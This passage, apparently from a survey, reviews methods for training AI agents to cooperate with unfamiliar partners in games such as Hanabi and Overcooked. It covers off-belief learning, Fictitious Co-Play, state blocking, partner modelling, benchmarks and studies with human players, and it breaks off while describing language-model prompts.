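In Hanabi, calculating the probabilities of all histories would take too long, so a network learns from random games to predict a player's hidden cards. At each turn in training, the program samples a hand from these predictions, simulates the player's move and the partner's reply as if the hand were real, and uses the outcome to update the agent's Q-values.

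Hu and colleagues proved that in turn-based games the same π₀ always leads to the same π₁, so agents from separate runs should be compatible. They then repeated the process with π₁ in place of π₀. At this second level, an agent assumes that its partner has been sharing useful facts, so when the partner points out a card, the agent can infer that the card is probably worth playing. The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. Rank Bot, one of the Other-Play agents, signals mainly with ranks. Color Bot received extra reward early in training for hinting at colours, and Clone Bot imitates recorded games between people.

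| Agent | Self-play | Other runs of the same method | Rank Bot | Color Bot | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 10.8 | 13.2 | 13.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.4 | 23.2 | 16.0 | 18.7 | 16.0 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 14.5 | 21.8 | 16.8 |

Level 1 agents can earn nearly 21 points without any conventions. Other-Play does well across its own runs but poorly with Color Bot and Clone Bot, which follow other conventions. Off-belief learning does much better with both. Further levels don't help with every partner, though, since level 4 scores lower than level 2 with Rank Bot.

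The proof doesn't cover games in which players act at the same time. If two robots must choose a side of the doorway at the same moment, there are no past actions to reinterpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play. A designer can avoid this by treating one robot as the first to choose, but the result may depend on which robot that is, so the other designer would have to pick the same order. Off-belief learning needs no examples of partners, but it relies on an assumption about how they reason, and its agents don't adapt to a partner during a game.

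### Practising with varied partners

An agent can also prepare for strangers by practising with many different partners. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, proposed a simple version called Fictitious Co-Play, or FCP:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, with different random seeds.
2. Save each agent three times: before training, when it has reached half of its final reward, and at the end. This gives 96 partners.
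3. Freeze these partners and train a new agent to get the best average result with them.

Agents trained from different random seeds may settle on different conventions, and copies saved earlier in training stand in for less skilled partners. These partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

Strouse and colleagues tested this in Overcooked with three kinds of partner that the agent had not trained with. The table gives the average number of soups delivered in 540 steps across five kitchens.

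| Test partner | FCP | Final copies only | Final copies only, but with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Other self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The earlier copies made the biggest difference. An agent that practises only with experts never has to do a partner's share of the work. Varying the partners' networks helped only when the earlier copies were missing. The last row is a less demanding test, because FCP had practised with untrained agents of the same sort.

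FCP assumes that the new partner will resemble a self-play agent at some stage of its training. Hu and colleagues had also trained a population of agents in Hanabi, but did not get high cross-play scores. Different random seeds may not produce the convention that a new partner uses.

Other methods therefore reward the practice partners for being different. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark for ad hoc teamwork, summarises and tests two of these methods, BRDiv and CoMeDi. BRDiv trains each practice partner together with its own best response. It rewards high returns when a partner plays with its own best response and low returns when it plays with another partner's. In the doorway game, a robot that keeps left and one that keeps right would count as different, because the best response to one collides with the other.

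A partner can also get low returns with strangers by sabotaging the task. Suppose a robot keeps right but blocks the doorway unless the other robot first makes a small turn. The best response trained with this robot learns to make the turn, but the other best responses don't, so BRDiv would count the robot as different. But practising with it teaches an agent little about partners that are trying to get through.

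CoMeDi tries to avoid this by training partners one after another. Each new partner should do well with itself, badly with the earlier partners, and well when it starts from situations that arise when conventions partly clash. A robot that blocks the doorway in such situations fails the last of these aims. Both methods assume that the differences that matter are those that call for a different response. They still rely on real partners resembling some of the generated ones.

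### Varying the environment

Two agents that always practise in the same kitchen can memorise a routine for it. Cross-environment cooperation makes this harder by training agents through self-play in many computer-generated environments. The agents should then learn habits that work anywhere, such as making way for each other, and these may also work with a partner they have never met. The designer needs a program that can generate suitable environments and has to assume that agents that can handle new environments can also handle new partners.

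Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, look for a similar effect in a single environment. Their method, State-Blocked Coordination or SBC, penalises practice partners for entering certain states. If S̃ is the set of blocked states, the reward for moving from s to s′ becomes

$$\tilde R(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')-\alpha\,\mathbb{1}[s'\in\tilde S]$$

where α is the size of the penalty and the last factor is 1 if s′ is blocked and 0 otherwise. In practice, a penalty that grows as the agents get closer to a blocked state works better.

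The method trains two policies together. The first receives the list of blocked states, which keeps changing, so it learns many ways to do the task. If its usual path through a kitchen is blocked, for example, it may go round the other way. The second policy, which will be used with unfamiliar teammates, receives the ordinary reward and no list. It trains about half the time with copies of itself and half the time with the first policy.

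Blocking an essential state, such as the one where a chef picks up a plate, would produce a useless partner. The program therefore estimates ΔV, the value the team loses when a state is blocked, and chooses which states to block with a probability proportional to exp(−βΔV). It raises β from 0 to 1 during training. If blocking one state reduces the team's value by 3 points and blocking another reduces it by 0.5, the program is equally likely to block either at first, but by the end it is about 12 times as likely to block the second.

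In one test, four agents start in the middle of a small grid and must each go to a different one of four goals, which allows 24 possible assignments. Agents trained by ordinary self-play averaged 990 points with their own copies and 77 with agents from other runs. When paired across runs, FCP agents scored 236 and SBC agents scored 957. The next table gives scores in four Overcooked kitchens, with self-play first and cross-play second.

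| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | FCP | Cross-environment cooperation | SBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 253 / 187 | 224 / 227 | 221 / 219 | 257 / 256 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 / 41 | 159 / 166 | 203 / 175 | 333 / 316 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 / 10 | 128 / 140 | 112 / 81 | 193 / 160 |
| Counter Circuit | 158 / 32 | 103 / 107 | 82 / 52 | 246 / 168 |

SBC had the best cross-play score in every kitchen and the best average with partners from other training methods. In Counter Circuit, its cross-play score fell from 168 to 38 without the partners that avoid blocked states, and to 119 when the program chose the blocked states without regard to their value.

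However, the comparison favours SBC in two ways. Kang and colleagues chose SBC's penalty and number of blocked states separately for each kitchen, but kept each competing method's settings the same in every kitchen. They also based the practice environments for cross-environment cooperation on only the five standard kitchens, although that method depends on variety.

SBC assumes that partners differ mainly in which states they pass through, which is plausible for robots choosing a path. But in both of Kang and colleagues' test games, every agent sees everything, so it is unclear whether blocking states would prepare an agent for unfamiliar hints in Hanabi.

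### Working out who the partner is

An agent trained with many partners may learn a compromise that works acceptably with all of them but is not the best strategy for any of them. An agent can instead identify its partner during play and adapt to it.

PLASTIC, which Barrett and colleagues developed for ad hoc teamwork, does this with a library of past teammates. The agent keeps a model of each type of teammate and a suitable response to it. It then uses the new teammate's actions to update the probability of each type k:

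$$P(k \mid a_1,\dots,a_t)\ \propto\ P(k)\prod_{j=1}^{t}P(a_j\mid h_j,k)$$

Here aⱼ is the teammate's action at step j and hⱼ is the history before it. Suppose the library contains two models that are initially equally likely, one of a robot that steps left 90% of the time and one of a robot that steps right 90% of the time. After the teammate steps left once, the probability of the first model is 90%. After a second step left, it is nearly 99%. If the teammate actually copies the other robot's last action, neither model fits, and the agent may become confident in a wrong answer.

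LIAM and MeLIBA replace the library with a learned description. In LIAM, one network turns the agent's history into a short list of numbers, and a second network tries to reconstruct the partner's observations and actions from them. The agent's policy uses these numbers as an extra input. After training, the agent needs only its own history, not its partner's observations. MeLIBA learns from many partners how to update a description of the current one, including how uncertain that description still is. Neither method requires anyone to name the types of teammate, but the practice partners determine which differences the networks learn to distinguish.

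Ni and colleagues went back to separate types but let a program find them. Their method first trains a pool of agent pairs and measures how similar two pairs A and B are by comparing cross-play with self-play:

$$s(A,B)=\frac{J(A_1,B_2)+J(B_1,A_2)}{J(A_1,A_2)+J(B_1,B_2)}$$

If both pairs score 200 by themselves, and the two mixed pairs score 150 and 130, the similarity is 280/400 = 0.7. The program groups similar pairs and trains one best response for each group. One network for each group, and one for all partners together, learn to predict what a partner intends to do next, such as picking up an onion or delivering a dish. During play, the agent uses the best response for the group whose network's predictions are closest to those of the network for all partners. Its first choice is random because it has seen nothing at the start of a game.

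In Overcooked, this approach did at least as well as a single best response in six of seven kitchens when the agents could see everything, and in all seven when they could not. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, its advantage grew with the number of practice partners. However, the test partners came from the same kind of training as the practice partners, so a new partner was more likely to belong to one of the known groups.

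The designer also has to list the partner's possible intentions. Ni and colleagues used 44, but lists of 11 or 6 gave similar results. Even replacing the intentions with the six basic actions, such as moving left, made only a small difference. A detailed list of intentions may therefore not be worth much effort in Overcooked.

### Testing with strangers

Researchers usually start with a cross-play matrix, in which each row is an agent, each column is a partner, and each cell is the pair's average return. If the rows and columns list the same training runs, the diagonal contains self-play scores and all other cells contain cross-play scores.

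The pattern of scores in the matrix can reveal more than their average. In the game with the light and the barrier, the matrix for self-play agents looks like a checkerboard of 10 and −10 because the runs settled on two opposite codes. Agents that always ended the game for almost no reward would have a similar average, but every cell would hold the same low score. Those agents would need to learn the game, whereas the self-play agents need a way to agree on a code.

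The gap between self-play and cross-play scores can also be a misleading measure of how well an agent works with strangers. In Counter Circuit, the gap is 4 points for FCP and 78 for SBC, but SBC scores 61 points more than FCP with strangers. FCP's gap is small partly because it does poorly with its own copies, which it never met in training.

Other-Play's scores with Color Bot show that testing an agent only with other runs of the same algorithm is not enough. A more thorough test also includes learned agents from other algorithms, hand-designed agents, and agents based on recordings of people. None of these partners should have influenced the agent's training or the choice of settings.

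Scores with different partners are hard to compare, since a low score may only mean that the partner is weak. *JaxAHT* therefore divides the return of agent π with partner ρ by the return of the best response to that partner:

$$\text{normalised return}=\frac{J(\pi,\rho)}{J(\mathrm{BR}(\rho),\rho)}$$

Suppose an agent and a slow partner in Overcooked deliver 4 dishes, for 80 points, while the best response to this partner would deliver 6, for 120. The agent's normalised return is 80/120, or 0.67. With a fast partner, they deliver 6 dishes for 120 points, but the best response would deliver 12 for 240. The agent's score is higher, but its normalised return is 0.5, so it makes worse use of the fast partner.

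The weak point of this measure is the denominator, because finding the true best response is usually impractical. JaxAHT instead trained an agent with PPO for each test partner, paired every partner with every one of these agents, and used the highest return for each partner. Later, agents trained with varied partners sometimes beat this supposed upper limit. In the example, if training had found a response to the slow partner that delivered only 5 dishes, the agent would appear to reach 80/100, or 0.8.

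The researchers think varied practice had taught these agents skills that were hard to learn with one difficult partner, so they raised the limits for their final comparison. The problem also affects methods such as BRDiv that use best responses in training. Two partners may seem to need different responses simply because training failed to find one that suits both.

### A comparison with equal compute

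New methods often look best in the papers that introduce them, where researchers may tune their own method more carefully than the others. JaxAHT makes fairer comparisons practical by training many agents at once on a graphics processor. Training LIAM 300 times this way took about two hours on one processor, compared with an estimated 202 hours with earlier software.

The researchers compared methods on five tasks. Two were grids of different sizes on which agents collect food, sometimes by standing next to it together. The others were two Overcooked kitchens (Cramped Room and Coordination Ring) and a small version of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks. They tried up to 140 settings for each method on each task and picked the best using a separate set of partners. The final test partners included hand-written agents and learned agents from several algorithms. For the food and cooking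 tasks, they also included agents based on human play.

Methods of the same kind trained for the same number of steps. On most tasks, methods that create practice partners had 195 million steps in total, including the training of the final agent, while methods that only train an agent with existing partners had 30 million. Both totals were twice as large for Coordination Ring, where agents learned more slowly.

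No method did best on every task, but FCP, CoMeDi and ROTATE were the strongest overall, and each came first at least once. ROTATE repeatedly creates partners with which the current agent falls far short of a best response, then trains the agent with them. FCP's success is surprising because several of the newer methods were designed to overcome its limits. The researchers suggest that earlier comparisons may not have controlled the amount of computing as carefully. The choice of test partners may also matter, since some came from CoMeDi and others from the kind of self-play that FCP uses to create its partners.

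To test partner modelling, the researchers compared LIAM and MeLIBA with ordinary PPO, which had memory but no explicit model of the partner. All three did about equally well at collecting food. In the small version of Hanabi, the two modelling methods did markedly worse than PPO. But in the Overcooked kitchens, MeLIBA did clearly better than both other methods, and LIAM beat PPO in Cramped Room.

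The researchers attribute the difference to roles. If one chef brings onions, the other should deliver soup, so the best response changes sharply with the partner. Where roles matter less, an agent with memory may learn enough about its partner without a separate model, and the extra task of training one can then interfere with learning the game. This explanation fits the results, but the study didn't test it by varying the roles within a single game.

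### Sequence models that did not adapt

Many of the agents above learn one policy in advance and adapt little during play. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether sequence models can adapt to a partner from a record of their games together, without further training. Its benchmark, ICRL4AHT, uses OvercookedV2, which deducts points for delivering the wrong soup.

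The training data recorded how PPO agents improved as they trained with 80 learned partners. Two kinds of transformer, the type of network behind language models, then learned from about 150 million steps of these records. Algorithm Distillation predicts the next action in a record. If it has learned how the agents improved, it should also improve when it plays with a new partner. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer, or DPT, uses a sample of earlier steps to predict what the fully trained agent would do. A third model, based on a method called AMAGO, learned from the same data but was trained directly to earn a high reward.

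All the training partners were learned, while the main tests used only hand-written partners from four families, ranging from one that needs a lot of help to one that does most of the work itself. The table gives average returns over all families and kitchens, and includes an agent that acts at random for comparison.

| Test | Algorithm Distillation | DPT | AMAGO | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
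| New partners, familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| New partners, new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

In familiar kitchens, the trained models did barely better than random actions, and in new kitchens they did worse. The worst results came in a familiar kitchen with the partners that need the most help, where Algorithm Distillation scored −18.0 and DPT scored −23.4, while random actions scored 0.0. The two models evidently scored below zero because they delivered the wrong soup.

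The averages depend heavily on the partner. In four of the six familiar kitchens, even the random agent scored between 35 and 40 with the most capable partners, and the two transformers scored 40. Dividing these scores by the best response's return would show how much of them a good teammate could have added.

The lack of improvement over time is stronger evidence against adaptation. Each agent played 100 episodes with the same partner, whose policy never changed. On average, returns differed little between the first 20 episodes and the last 20.

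One possible reason is that the models usually had too little history to work from. Each training record covers 146 episodes, but the standard models received only the last 500 steps, or five episodes, and an agent may improve very little in that time. Jing and colleagues extended this to as many as 10,000 steps, which helped somewhat in easier cases but not in the hardest. Adding what the partner had just done to the models' input gave mixed results. Larger models did slightly better but still didn't improve during play, though the largest had only 12 layers, which is small by current standards.

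Switching from learned to hand-written partners made the test harder, but it doesn't explain the whole failure. When Jing and colleagues tested the two transformers with learned partners held out of training, scores in familiar kitchens were moderately better, but the models still showed little sign of adapting as they played.

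## What happens when the new teammate is a person?

The partners in Jing and colleagues' benchmark followed the same policy for 100 episodes, but a person changes during play. People learn to work around a partner's habits and sometimes give up on a partner whose actions seem to make no sense. They also form opinions of their teammates, which a team score doesn't measure.

### Training with an imitation of people

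Self-play had produced agents that beat human experts at games such as Go, but Carroll and colleagues argued in 2019 that this success would not carry over to cooperation with people. In a competitive game, an opponent's mistake can only help the agent, so an agent that plans for the worst and expects 3 points may get 7. In a cooperative game, an agent may choose an option worth 8 points if both players do their part, then get only 1 because the person does something else.

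The study tested this in Overcooked with three kinds of agent. The first learned by self-play. The second learned in a population of three agents that practised with one another, and altered copies of the best agent replaced the worst. The third learned a best response to a clone of human play. In most kitchens, this third agent trained first by self-play and then gradually switched to the clone, because agents that practised with the clone from the start tended to leave all the cooking to the clone.

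Sixty people recruited online each played in all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the clone earned the highest average reward in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better of the other two agents in the remaining two. Across all five kitchens, it did significantly better than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the agent from the population (p < 0.01). In some kitchens, a person paired with this agent did significantly better than two people playing together.

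These figures leave out 41 games. In some, the person did nothing, and in others the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see how it would react. When Carroll and colleagues put the uncooperative games back in, the advantage over self-play was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

The games suggest why the self-play agents did worse. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only one of the two pots, and waited beside it while the person filled the other. In Coordination Ring, they kept going round one way, bumping into the person until the person gave way. The agent trained with the clone used both pots and often let the person choose the route. People learned to work around the self-play agents, which may be why the differences were smaller than in simulation, where a second clone took the person's place.

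It is less clear that the clone helped because it resembled people. Its play was also more erratic than a self-play partner's, so it led the agent into more varied situations, and this variety may explain the benefit. Carroll and colleagues considered this explanation unlikely, but it became more plausible when Gessler and colleagues later raised cross-play scores in the same kitchens just by varying the starting positions.

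Clones are also imperfect test partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared clones with recordings of people in three kitchens, measuring the share of the onions and deliveries that each player handled. People's shares covered a wider range than the clones'. An agent could therefore do well with a clone but have trouble with a person, such as one who cooks constantly and leaves every delivery to the partner. Researchers still use such stand-ins because they are cheap, as in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*.

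### SmartBot and Other-Play with human partners

Carroll and colleagues did not pair anyone with a hand-designed partner. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared learned and hand-designed partners directly. The paper also lists published scores from earlier trials, in which people averaged about 15 points with two rule-based agents, 15.8 with Other-Play, and only 9.2 with the SAD agent that predicts its own cards, despite that agent's high cross-play score. The earlier trials differed in their players and decks, so they could not show which approach works better with people.

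Siu and colleagues chose SmartBot, which keeps track of what each player can know, because it had the highest self-play score of any rule-based agent. They chose Other-Play, whose training discourages arbitrary conventions, because it had the highest cross-play score. They expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it.

Each of the 29 participants played a practice game, then three games with one agent and three with the other. Nobody told them which agent was which, and the order varied. After every game, they rated statements such as "I do not trust the agent" from 1 to 7. At the end, they compared the two agents directly.

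Scores did not differ significantly between the two agents (p = 0.709), but a study of this size could miss a moderate difference. Scores were higher in the second set of games than in the first, probably because people were still learning.

The opinions were much more one-sided. Participants favoured SmartBot on all seven questions about which agent they preferred, trusted and understood, which understood them, and which was more reliable, played better and knew the game better. Each result remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. Only the question about mental workload showed no clear difference. The comments suggest that Other-Play sometimes took little effort because people had given up on it. One participant complained that they gave it information about a card and it then threw the card away.

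Some people preferred SmartBot even though they scored far more with Other-Play. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and all three stated the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Over three games with each agent, they totaled 57, 68 and 70 points with Other-Play, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot.

Experts rated Other-Play lower than novices did, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues counted the 19 people who rated their own experience above 5 out of 7 as experts and the other 10 as novices. The gap in Other-Play's ratings, measured as Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation), was 0.75 for "the team is playing well" and above 1 for four statements about teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding. A value of 0.8 is usually considered large. These effect sizes compare experts with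 novices and don't measure how strongly people preferred SmartBot overall.

The gaps are also less certain than they look, because the test seems to treat 87 ratings, three from each person, as if they came from 87 different people. The sample had more experts than novices, so a group of beginners might have shown a weaker preference for SmartBot.

The choice of agents matters even more. SmartBot follows common human conventions, while Other-Play is trained on the assumption that its partner has also prepared to play with strangers. Human players usually learn with a regular group, agreeing on conventions beforehand and discussing games afterwards. So the study compared agents with and without human conventions as much as it compared rules with learning. A learned agent with more familiar conventions might have done better.

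### What makes people like a teammate

The same group tested more agents in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025). Each of 241 participants played four games with one agent and four with another, and the first game with each didn't count. The agents included SmartBot, another rule-based program called HolmesBot, Other-Play, three levels of off-belief learning and an agent that chose moves at random. The teamwork rating was the sum of six answers about teamwork, trust, understanding and predictability.

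The off-belief learning agents, whose training stops them from treating a partner's actions as coded messages, received some of the highest ratings. So people can prefer a learned agent to a rule-based one.

SmartBot and Other-Play received similar ratings this time. The change may be due to the participants' inexperience. Only 93 of the 241 rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or more out of 7, and novices in the first study had rated the two agents about equally.

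Siu and colleagues then looked for measurements that predict the teamwork rating. The table gives each measurement's correlation with the rating, leaving out the random agent because it distorts several of the correlations. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Measurement | Correlation with the teamwork rating |
|---|---|
| Score with the human partner | 0.20 |
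| Agent's score with a copy of itself | 0.17 |
| Agent's score with other runs of the same algorithm | 0.23 |
| Agent's score with unrelated agents | 0.05, not significant |
| Variety of the agent's actions | 0.30 |
| How strongly one player's action depends on the previous one | 0.33, with a curved fit |
| How often the agent discards a card it could tell was playable | −0.20 |
| How often the agent plays a card it could tell was playable | 0.17 |

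Participants earned an extra dollar for each point of their average score, so they had a reason to care about it. Yet the score accounted for only about 4% of the variation in ratings (a correlation of 0.20). None of the other measurements strongly predicted the ratings either.

Scores with unrelated agents (cross-play), a common test for ad hoc teamwork, did not predict which agents would score higher with people. Other-Play averaged 16.4 in that test, and the off-belief learning agents averaged between 12.5 and 14.8, but the off-belief learning agents scored higher with people.

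Obvious mistakes seem to matter a lot. Participants could press a button whenever a move looked questionable. Of the presses after an agent played a card, 43% were for a card that earlier information had ruled out. Such moves made up about 1% or less of the agents' actions when they played with one another. Siu and colleagues suggest penalising moves that look like mistakes to a person during training, even those that are good in the long run.

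They also estimate that discarding playable cards 1 percentage point more often lowers the rating by 9 points on a 35-point scale. This estimate is shaky because no agent except the random one made this mistake in more than 0.5% of its moves. The measurements from games between agents also had only one value per agent, so those correlations depend on seven agents, or fewer for the score with other runs of the same algorithm, however many people took part.

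Neither study had participants play with another person for comparison, but *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) did. Each of its 94 participants played two rounds with another person, two with the rule-based agent Piers, and two with a Rainbow agent that had learned by playing with Piers. The study uses these games to develop questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems, which could make later trials easier to compare.

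### Recorded play instead of expert rules

Siu and colleagues could not include agents trained on human play because the agents' developers had not released them. To obtain knowledge about human teammates, a designer can collect recordings of human play and let an algorithm imitate them, instead of asking an expert to write down how people cooperate.

Further reinforcement learning makes a clone more reliable, but the clone may then drift towards conventions that no person uses. Human-regularised learning limits this drift by rewarding good results and penalising departures from human style. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, first train a clone π_BC and then adjust a copy of it, π_θ, to minimise the loss

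$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta)+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{BC}}(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h)\big)$$

Here h is what the player has observed and done, and L_RL is the loss from an independent version of PPO, which falls as the agent makes better moves more likely. The weight λ is between 0 and 1. At 0, only the game's reward counts, and at 1, only the imitation does. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the clone:

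$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Suppose the clone gives a hint 80% of the time and discards 20% of the time. If the new policy does each half the time, the divergence is 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4, or about 0.19. If the new policy gives a hint only 1% of the time, the divergence is about 3.2. The agent can therefore change how often it does what people do, but the penalty is large if it almost never does it.

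### Results by the player's skill

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a related method in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*. They started with about 240,000 two-player Hanabi games from a public website, where people averaged 15.9 points. A clone trained to imitate these players averaged 19.7 when paired with a copy of itself. A second agent, trained to score as high as possible with the clone, reached 23.2 with it, which is suspiciously high for such a weak partner. Hu and colleagues think this agent had learned to exploit faults in the clone that real people don't share.

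Their own agent, piKL3, limits this by weighing the expected score of a move against how likely a person would be to make it:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\big[Q(h,a)+\lambda\log\pi_{\text{BC}}(a\mid h)\big]$$

Suppose λ is 0.1 and two moves have expected scores of 20.0 and 20.2, but people choose the first 50% of the time and the second 1% of the time. The adjusted values are about 19.9 and 19.7, so the agent chooses the move that people choose more often. If the rarer move had an expected score of 21, its adjusted value would be about 20.5 and the agent would choose it.

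piKL3 uses this idea in three stages:

1. A program searches for better moves than the clone's, using several values of λ. A high λ gives players close to the average person, and a low one gives stronger players. A network then learns to imitate all of them.
2. The agent learns a best response to these players by Q-learning, with λ set to 0.1 so that human habits mostly settle close decisions.
3. During a game, the agent simulates the results of its possible moves before choosing one. This time, the penalty keeps it close to the policy from the second stage unless the search finds a much better move.

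Producing the practice games for the first stage took 500 graphics processors 42 hours.

Hu and colleagues recruited 56 players of varied skill. Each played one game with a human expert, one with the best response to the plain clone and one with piKL3. The players couldn't chat, and random usernames and delayed moves helped hide which partners were programs. A team that lost all its lives scored 0. The table gives average scores.

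| Player's own estimate of their skill | With a human expert | With the best response to the clone | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer (2 people) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Beginner (17) | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| Expert (14) | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |
| All (56) | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |

Experts played very well with one another, but when paired with beginners, they did worse than the learned agents did. Each expert had played for more than 500 hours. Many experienced players use a few well-known sets of conventions, which beginners may not know. The learned agents had practised with imitations of a broader group of players.

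Hu and colleagues conclude that piKL3 did better than human experts in such mixed teams. The evidence is suggestive at best, because piKL3 led by 2.6 points and each average has a standard error of 1.3 to 1.5 points. The two learned agents' scores were too close to tell which agent did better.

Hu and colleagues therefore asked experts to play repeatedly with both agents, up to 20 games each. These players knew which agent they were playing with. They averaged 22.2 points over 113 games with piKL3 and 21.2 over 111 games with the other agent (p = 0.097). They got a perfect score in 32% of games with piKL3 and 23% with the other (p = 0.058). Both results favour piKL3, but the simpler method came close. Hu and colleagues did not test the three stages separately, so it is also unclear which of them helped.

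### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

Few research groups can repeat such trials, and the recordings used to build earlier human stand-ins were not public. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore made stand-ins that anyone can use to test an agent. They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player Hanabi games from another website and trained four stand-ins with the combined loss, two for each team size.

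The extra reinforcement learning mattered most with three players, where plain clones lost all their lives in 66% to 76% of games with copies of themselves, while the finished stand-ins did so in less than 0.4%. The stand-ins still resembled people in several ways. With two players, they predicted 63% of human moves correctly, 3 to 8 percentage points less than the clones. When a hint was available, they gave one 45% to 48% of the time, compared with 47% for people in the recordings.

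Researchers can download 3,079 of the games to train their own agents. The stand-ins and the rest of the recordings stay private. A research group registers its experiment in advance and gets one run of 1,000 games with the stand-ins over the internet, which makes it hard to tune an agent to the stand-ins. The table gives the average scores from the first leaderboard.

| Agent | Two players | Three players |
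|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.0 | not tested |
| Best response to a clone | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Other-Play | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Human-regularised learning | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with a description of the H-group conventions | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, without it | 5.4 | 14.4 |
| Clone | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| *Best response to a clone of all the recordings* | *22.6* | *18.8* |
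| *The stand-ins themselves* | *22.8* | *20.9* |

The clone, the first best response and the human-regularised agent learned only from the released games. The last two rows, in italics, give the scores achievable with all the recordings. With two players, the best response to a clone scored 19.4 with 1,858 recorded games and 22.6 with the full collection. The second score somewhat overstates how well the method works, because that clone learned from the same games as the stand-ins.

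Off-belief learning beat every agent that used the released games, although it used no human data. This is possibly because its higher-level agents treat a hinted card as probably worth playing, much as players who follow the H-group's Good Touch Principle do. Here, a suitable assumption about how partners reason was more useful than a small set of recorded games. Fictitious Co-Play did much worse, although similar training had worked well with people in Overcooked.

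DeepSeek-R1, a language model released in early 2025 with no special training for Hanabi, ranked first in the three-player table, which did not include off-belief learning. With two players, giving it a description of the conventions nearly doubled its average score, but its median score was still 0. These results come from only 100 games and are weak evidence of how the much stronger models available now would perform.

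Other agents' scores also varied widely between games, which the averages don't show. With two players, Other-Play had a median of 19 but an average of 13.9, because it often did well and sometimes failed badly.

All the recorded players used the H-group conventions, so an agent that learns from these games still relies on hand-designed cooperation, even though nobody programmed the conventions into it. The stand-ins therefore represent a particular community of players. The released two-player games average 23.4 points, far above the 15.9 in Hu and colleagues' recordings, so an agent that scores well in the challenge may still struggle with beginners. Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested the stand-ins with real people, which they call the ultimate check.

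### Practice partners with human limits

Designers can also use general knowledge about people when they have no recordings. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, build practice partners from measurements of human reaction and perception. In their game, two players must land a spacecraft together, with one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters.

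Each practice partner reacts to a view of the game that is typically 80 to 110 milliseconds old, and its key presses take effect another 60 to 80 milliseconds later. It must then pause before acting again, and it misses small changes in speed and angle. These delays and limits vary between partners, so the agent practices with slow and fast partners without anyone having to write a different strategy for each.

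Agents that trained with 45 of these partners did about as well in cross-play as agents trained with the strongest competing methods, and early results suggest that the partners play more like people than unrestricted agents do. The method suits tasks where timing is the main difficulty. It would be less useful in Hanabi, because an agent can't infer what people's hints mean from how quickly they react.

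Simmons and colleagues plan a trial to test whether human partners rank the agents in the same order as cross-play does. The two rankings differed in Siu and colleagues' larger Hanabi study.

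## Can language models supply the missing domain knowledge?

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text, so it can give a team knowledge that nobody collected for the task. Its training text may include the rules of Hanabi, the usual advice about hints and the ways programmers divide work. Such knowledge let DeepSeek-R1 play with the human stand-ins without special training, and let the models in CRAFT write rewards for robots.

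People still decide much of how language models work together. They write prompts, the instructions a model receives before it acts. They often assign roles and set a workflow, which fixes who acts when and who sees whose output. A team of language models is therefore partly learned and partly hand-designed. The models' training text should help them most with understanding how the environment works. It is less clear that it helps them divide up a task or predict what a particular teammate will do.

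### Hanabi without special training

In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models in Hanabi with two to five players. Every player in a team was a separate copy of the same model. Each model played ten games per team size, and all models got the same deals. A team that lost its third life kept its points, so the scores are higher than they would be under the rule that gives such a team 0.

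The researchers wrote three prompts:

- **Watson** describes the current state of the game, including what hints have directly told each player.
- **Sherlock** adds the colours and ranks that each card could still have, some general strategy, and an instruction to work out probabilities before choosing a move.
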